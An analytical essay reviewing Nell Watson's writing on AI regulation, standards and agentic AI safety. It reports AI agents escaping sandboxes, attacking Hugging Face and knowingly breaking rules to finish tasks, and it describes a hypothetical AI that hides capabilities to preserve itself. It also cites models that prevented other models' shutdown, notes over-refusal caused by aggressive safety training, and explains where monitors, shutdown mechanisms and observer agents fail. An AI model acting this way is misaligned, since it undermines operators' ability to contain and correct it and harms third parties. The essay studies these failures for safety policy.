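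The same argument has reappeared in debates over rules that use computing power to decide which AI models are dangerous. An article in Lawfare criticised New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, warning that rules written for older technology would govern newer technology. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball also said he expected computing thresholds to become outdated and preferred to regulate companies instead of models. He had opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53. A defender of RAISE and SB 1047 replied in Lawfare that many of these criticisms are accurate but do not justify rejecting the laws, and that both are far better than the average AI bill.

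Durrani (2023), in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*, doubted top-down regulation more broadly. He wrote that politicians are "notorious" for rules that are "cumbersome, late and miss the point". He does not mention Watson, but she would agree with much of this. The postponement of the EU's rules supports his point about lateness. But he didn't trust technology firms to act in the public interest either, and he concluded that people should use AI "wisely" without saying who would make them do so.

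The last two entries on Watson's list concern political taboos. She worries that people may keep AI away from sensitive problems or controversial data, or train it to ignore "uncomfortable truths", for example that women as a group are physically less strong than men. She writes that such a blind spot could lead to "runaway effects", but doesn't say how, and she cites no law that requires either practice. A better example came in 2024, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures after the company tuned it to show diverse people. Watson mentioned this on Multiverses, but blamed it on haste and poor testing.

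Watson writes that regulation should be "generally a beneficial aspect for AI ethics", provided it is not too inflexible, restrictive or politicised. On the catastrophic risk named in her title, she says only that greater transparency and accountability should help, since they make it easier to know what a system might do and who is to blame. She is most emphatic about politics, writing that technology regulation must "NEVER" become a polarising issue. She expects that without support from both main parties, many people will ignore the rules and others will use them as a "cudgel" against opponents.

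### From voluntary standards to law

Watson expects voluntary standards and binding laws to reinforce each other. If a government writes a standard into its tenders, every company that wants the contract has to comply. Professional credentials and established practice can have a similar effect, and she calls this kind of influence soft law.

On Multiverses she explained how a working group writes such a standard. The group picks a quality, such as transparency, and lists what encourages it (e.g. open-source software) and what discourages it (e.g. fear of losing trade secrets). It breaks these factors down and decides what evidence would show that a company has dealt with each one. Assessors can then score a system and the organisation behind it from one to five on each point. In 2024 Watson and Hessami were using this method with about 25 volunteers to write guidelines for agentic AI, and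 Watson took the draft to a meeting with EU policy specialists in Brussels.

The scores are meant to create competition. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, she said a certified company can tell customers that its system is "quantifiably better than the competitor". She argued that people also adopt standards because they are efficient, so "a regulator with a cudgel" is not always needed.

That last argument works better for Wi-Fi than for safety. A manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard loses sales because its product won't connect, whereas a company that ignores a safety standard may save time and money while other people bear the risk. Customers may still prefer a certified product, but the person harmed may not be a customer, as when hiring software wrongly rejects a job applicant. In such cases the pressure to comply has to come from public buyers, courts or legislators.

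Who writes the standards also matters. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark warn of a "democratic deficit" when governments rely on industry for technical standards, because many of the choices involve values. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. This keeps the technical expertise that Watson wants from certification but makes buying it compulsory. Watson's own stake in certification is another reason to want public control over what the certificates mean.

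*Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) rejects the idea of responsible use as an "untenable middle ground". It argues that the problems lie in the systems, the companies behind them and the governments that depend on those companies, so a careful user cannot remove them. It also argues that a real need, such as the need for medical advice, doesn't prove that a chatbot meets it. The paper does not name Watson, but its criticism applies directly to someone who certifies responsible AI, because a certificate can make a harmful product look respectable.

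Watson already follows part of their advice. They want people to stop lumping different technologies together as "AI", and she recommends simple, interpretable systems or ordinary data science where mistakes have serious consequences. Their article is less helpful for people who have no choice about the systems that others use on them. An audit is useful to those people even if it also makes the company look good.

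### The EU AI Act and agents

In *How to Prevent Powerful AI from Exceeding Our Grasp*, an article for her publisher Kogan Page that appears to date from 2024, Watson welcomed the AI Act as an attempt to "curtail the worst excesses of AI". But she warned that the challenges of "far more capable – and potentially devious" agents remained unanswered.

Read literally, this goes too far. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* points out that the Act's lack of a definition of agents does not exempt them. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, and the companies that build the underlying models have their own duties. According to the security company Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*, the Act's transparency rules have also applied since August 2026. They include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, which is also the subject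 of one of the IEEE standards Watson has worked on.

She was largely right on substance. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that runs errands or writes software may fall outside that category. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act assumes a system with fixed boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and a clear division of responsibility between the companies involved. An agent that picks its own tools and adapts as it works fits none of these assumptions well. They also find that the Act falls short on reliability, privacy, fairness and oversight, and they doubt that regulators have enough money or expertise. Because of the postponement, even the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

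Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act pays relatively little attention to deliberate misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models demands extensive precautions against it. The European Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. In return, signatories can count on "increased trust". This is soft law much as Watson describes it. But Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that the constraints may end up weak because companies have so much discretion and so much influence over the standards.

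### What the American rules of 2025 and 2026 secure

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

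California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, but not until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

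The voluntary accord should therefore put auditors into companies at least a year before any state requires them. The state laws require things that a company has less reason to volunteer, such as prompt reports of its own failures, and they still apply if the company changes its mind. Their penalties are modest. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law's main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

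California and New York also let companies write their own safety frameworks, so a framework is only as demanding as the company makes it unless there is an outside standard to compare it with. The minimum standards due in January could fill that role, particularly if auditors in Illinois adopt them.

Watson's condition that regulation must not become partisan looks less likely to be met. All three states had Democratic governors when they passed these laws, while a Republican White House chose voluntary commitments. Both parties have acted, but so far they have preferred different kinds of rules.

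## The risk from autonomous systems and the limits of human oversight

Watson expects autonomous systems to do harm mainly while carrying out tasks people give them. Her examples range from a badly planned lunch to cybercrime, and they differ in how easily a person could notice the problem in time.

### How a harmless task goes wrong

In the Kogan Page article that warned of "devious" agents, Watson reused her example of a picnic at a mosque. Serving ham sandwiches would be a failure of value alignment, while serving each guest only a biscuit and a shot glass of water would be a failure of goal alignment.

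The two failures need different remedies. If the organiser asked for a full lunch for 40 people at £8 a head, the biscuit would no longer meet the brief, but ham sandwiches would. Teaching the agent Islamic dietary rules would rule out the ham, but it could still order 40 halal biscuits. Watson and Hessami therefore give goal alignment and value alignment separate chapters in *Safer Agentic AI*. This is a mild example, though, because anyone who glanced at the order would spot either mistake.

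In her other example in the article, an AI system told to cure a disease might conclude that it needs resources and influence, and turn to cybercrime to get them. The crime would serve an instrumental goal, meaning one that a system adopts because it helps achieve another. Money and influence help with almost any ambitious task, so a system could seek them whatever its mission was. The crime would be harder to catch than the behavior in the previous example, since operators might be watching the medical research while it took place elsewhere. Watson wrote that such goals are hard to prevent because they are so unpredictable, and acknowledged that many of the problems with agents had so far appeared only in laboratory and thought experiments.

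By 2026 there were real cases. In March, developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency, according to *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They had picked it because it might have material that would help them complete an internal test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The agents had been assigned to look for software vulnerabilities, so hacking was much closer to their task than cybercrime is to medicine in Watson's example. But nobody had asked them to attack another company, and they too did so as a means to an end.

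Watson contrasted "drift" with rebellion when she spoke to Gowri S in October 2025. "The danger isn't defiance, but untethered competence," she said. She also worried that people might hand over their judgement, curiosity and responsibility to machines.

"Drift" describes the motive in the Hugging Face case fairly well, since the agents were trying to finish a test. It fits the attack itself less well, because the attack was neither slow nor subtle. Drift is also hard to separate from defiance here. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" but did it anyway. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its work is doing more than drifting, even if it bears its operators no ill will.

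### Machines that judge people

Watson argues for human oversight largely with examples of older and simpler systems. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast she warned against blindly trusting what machines say about people, and her main example was the Post Office Horizon scandal in Britain. Horizon was the accounting software that Post Office branches used, and it contained no AI, though she described it as an algorithmic system designed to detect fraud. Because of faults, the software showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which defendants had little chance of obtaining.

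The Dutch child benefits scandal, her second example, did involve machine learning. The tax authority chose which childcare benefit claims to check using a self-learning model that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials then demanded that parents repay entire years of benefits over small mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Watson also mentioned Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on simple arithmetic. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and billed them if the result did not match the fortnightly earnings they had reported, so people with irregular work received bills for money they didn't owe.

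Watson concluded from these cases that people need to oversee such systems adequately, above all where a system affects someone's access to work, education or housing, or what happens to them in court or in hospital. She also concluded that riskier uses need technology that is well understood, has been "shaken down" in practice and is easy to explain.

Her second lesson would have helped most in the Netherlands, where a simpler scoring rule would have exposed the use of nationality. It would not have prevented the other two scandals, because anyone can understand Robodebt's averaging, and accounting software was mature long before Horizon. Horizon also had human oversight. Auditors, investigators, prosecutors and judges all looked at the cases, but they trusted the software over the people accused. An explanation protects people only if they can get it and someone with the power to reverse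 the decision will listen. The scandals are therefore better evidence for Watson's warning about trust than for her remedy.

### Controls for agents

In all three scandals, people had months or years to stop the harm. Agents may leave them much less time. According to the Kogan Page article promoting *Safer Agentic AI*, companies have usually assumed that a person would review an AI system's output before acting on it, but an agent can make dozens of decisions in sequence before anyone can intervene. If something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the fault lay in the agent's training, its instructions or its interpretation of them.

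The article compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. No human supervisor could have made that decision in time. Requiring approval for every step would give people time, but it would remove most of the reason for using an agent. A person who approves hundreds of steps a day also soon stops reading them.

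The article, which draws on the working group behind the book, recommends a mixture of controls instead:

- **Stated prohibitions.** The company specifies what the agent must never do, then tests whether it could obey the wording while violating the intent.
- **Least privilege.** The agent gets only the permissions its task requires, as a new contractor would.
- **Escalation.** Some functions run freely and others need approval, with more human involvement when risk rises or something unusual happens.
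- **Phased deployment.** The agent starts with low-risk tasks and moves on only after meeting targets for performance and alignment. The company keeps the ability to halt it or roll back at every stage.
- **Observer agents.** Where several agents work together, others monitor the group and intervene if problems develop.

The article calls its practices "proven". The events of 2026 show that some of them are much less reliable than that.

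### The containment failures of 2026

OpenAI's July test took place in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from the outside world. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks. In August it announced tighter sandboxing, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents, some affecting US and Australian government websites. On 20 September, despite the new measures, another agent got online from a sandbox, and OpenAI paused training again.

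If Ladish is right about what the models understood, a prohibition on its own did little. It is still worth writing down, because testers can check against it and a company will find it harder to claim afterwards that the limits were unclear.

Least privilege looks more useful. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar hacks in which someone had given the model internet access, either intentionally or by mistake, according to ABC News. A strict review of permissions would have caught the mistakes. But OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have any access, and the company blamed the September escape on "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". An agent may be able to reach more than it is allowed to, so a company has to keep testing its restrictions by attacking them.

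The September case also shows how escalation can fail after detection. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that stopping the agent took two and a half hours. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If that works, most of the delay in a similar case would come from noticing the breach and deciding to give the order.

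Rolling back is a weaker safeguard than halting. A company can restore its own database after an agent damages it, but it can't undo an attack on another company's database. Kahn reports that some of OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. No one can reliably recall an image from the internet.

Phased deployment leaves a gap because these failures happened during training and testing, before deployment begins. The trials meant to show whether an agent is safe therefore need strong containment of their own. It's also difficult to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. The agent that escaped in September was working on an information search, which sounds low-risk.

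Observer agents may be unavoidable when hundreds of agents act at once, because no human team could follow them all. But in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, models sometimes prevented another model from being shut down, so an observer could protect the agents it is supposed to watch. An observer can help raise the alarm, but stopping the system should not depend on it. The same goes for the self-checking routines that the Kogan Page article recommends companies build into agents. Limits on access and an independent means of stopping the agent deserve priority, since they can work even when the agent does not cooperate.

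### A psychiatry for machines

Watson and Hessami had already argued that such limits might not be enough. In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, published in *Electronics* in 2025, they describe 32 "dysfunctions" of AI systems in the style of a psychiatric manual. To exclude isolated errors, they count a pattern as a dysfunction only if it persists and significantly impairs the system's function or alignment. The idea has a precedent in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018).

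"Psychopathia Machinalis" sorts its 32 entries into seven groups, covering failures of knowledge, reasoning, alignment, self-image, tool use, resistance to harmful ideas, and values. "Synthetic confabulation" means making things up. "Parasitic hyperempathy" means putting a user's feelings before the truth. "Terminal value rebinding", in which a system gradually reinterprets its goals but keeps the same words for them, is close to what Watson later called drift. The paper rates two conditions as critical risks: misalignment that spreads between connected systems, and "Übermenschal ascendancy", in which an AI invents its own values and discards human constraints.

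The paper argues only briefly against relying on external constraints, saying that as systems become more agentic, "traditional external control-based alignment may prove insufficient". A hypothetical case study supplies some of the missing reasoning. In it, an AI wrongly connects its own safety shutdowns with certain harmless questions. It becomes averse to those questions, hides its ability to answer them, and finally decides that preserving itself matters more than telling the truth. An engineer who sees only the last stage may correct the lie but leave the original error in place. The paper also warns that outside pressure can cause problems. Overly aggressive safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and pressure to explain itself can teach it to invent explanations.

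Their alternative is "therapeutic alignment", which aims to give a system coherent reasoning, stable values and openness to correction. They call this goal artificial sanity. The paper translates several kinds of psychotherapy into engineering methods. Cognitive behavioural therapy becomes a search for contradictions in a model's written reasoning, followed by training on corrected versions. Insight-oriented therapy becomes a search for hidden goals using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Motivational interviewing becomes a series of questions about the gap between the model's behaviour and its stated values, with reinforcement for responses that show willingness to accept correction.

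Developers already use or study most of these techniques under other names. The more original claim is that engineers can use a diagnosis to choose among them, but the authors leave testing that to future research. Their reference for interpretability as a diagnostic tool is an unfinished entry labelled "a Placeholder".

The underlying idea is still attractive, particularly after 2026. A company that relies on restrictions has to block every way out in advance, including those it has not thought of. An agent with no inclination to leave its sandbox would ignore an opening the company had missed.

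### Does the psychiatric analogy work?

Watson and Hessami say their framework is "analogical, not literal" and does not imply that machines are conscious or suffer. They want it to give engineers, auditors and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* made the framework sound more alarming, but much of the list has little to do with going rogue. One of the 32 conditions is one user's data leaking into another user's session, which Watson and Hessami themselves attribute to an implementation bug. This hardly fits their requirement that each dysfunction have a distinct, AI-specific cause.

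Some of the examples also fit their labels poorly. The paper illustrates Übermenschal ascendancy, in which an AI discards all human constraints, with an agent that was researching taxes and tried to report its findings to the tax authorities through outdated software interfaces. The agent took unwelcome initiative, but it fell far short of discarding all constraints.

In a small pilot study, 12 professional colleagues read 20 short descriptions of incidents and picked a diagnosis for each from three options. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most popular answer, compared with about 48% expected from guessing. Two participants who described themselves as experts also agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The pilot suggests that people can use the diagnoses fairly consistently when given a shortlist. It does not show that they would pick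 the same diagnosis from all 32, or that the diagnosis would lead to the right repair.

In *M-CARE*, a framework for reporting AI behaviour as clinical cases, Jeong (2026) explains why a consistent label may still mislead. He argues for sorting conditions by cause rather than by symptom, though he does not mention Watson and Hessami. Early modern doctors classified fevers by their timing, although malaria, typhoid and a heart infection could produce the same pattern and needed different treatments. Likewise, two models may both make things up, one because its training data contains errors and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when its confidence is low. The first needs retraining, but new instructions may be enough for the second.

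*Psychopathia Machinalis* is open to this criticism because it classifies failures by behaviour, although it also lists presumed causes for each condition. This approach is practical because an operator can see the behaviour when something goes wrong but may need weeks to find the cause. Jeong's own evidence is also thin. Eight of his 20 cases are one agent's reports about itself, only one comes from an experiment that changed a single factor, and no other group has replicated any of them. A sensible auditor would use Watson and Hessami's labels to describe an incident and wait for evidence of its cause before choosing a treatment.

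### Checking for artificial sanity

Jeong's controlled experiment also shows how hard it would be to establish that a model is stable. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Left to themselves, they cooperated about 95% of the time. When one was told to win and be aggressive and the other never to lose, cooperation fell to about 20%, though neither instruction mentioned betrayal. The drop is not evidence of a disorder, since the models were told to compete, but someone who had seen only the first set of games might have concluded that cooperation was a fixed part of the model's character.

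A model's statements about itself are even weaker evidence. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them. None ruled out that the machine was only extrapolating from its training text. In one study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted the size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have given the answers its training text made likely, without being in any state resembling anxiety.

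Schulz and Scheuber asked whether AI can teach psychiatrists about people. Watson and Hessami do not claim that it can, but Schulz and Scheuber's doubt also applies to their work. A model that responds to "therapy" by calmly accepting criticism may be writing what a successfully treated patient would write.

Part of their method could help to test therapeutic alignment. Developers can copy a model exactly, treat one copy and compare it with the other, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. They can also check whether any improvement lasts in a new conversation with nothing carried over. If it disappears, it depended on the earlier conversation's text, and the model has not internalised it. If it lasts, they can test whether the treated copy also behaves better when it has tools, a goal and an opportunity to break the rules.

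All these checks are forms of oversight, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave differently elsewhere. So although artificial sanity could reduce the failures that external controls have to catch, it would not justify removing those controls. Without them, a company would have no way to notice if the model had only seemed sane or had stopped being so.

Watson and Hessami want a system that holds its values steadily and also accepts correction, but these aims can conflict. Steadiness makes slightly wrong values harder to fix, while anyone who gains access can talk a system out of good values if it accepts correction too easily. Watson and Hessami recognise one side of this problem by listing "ethical solipsism", the refusal of outside moral correction, as a dysfunction, but they do not say whose corrections a sane machine should accept.
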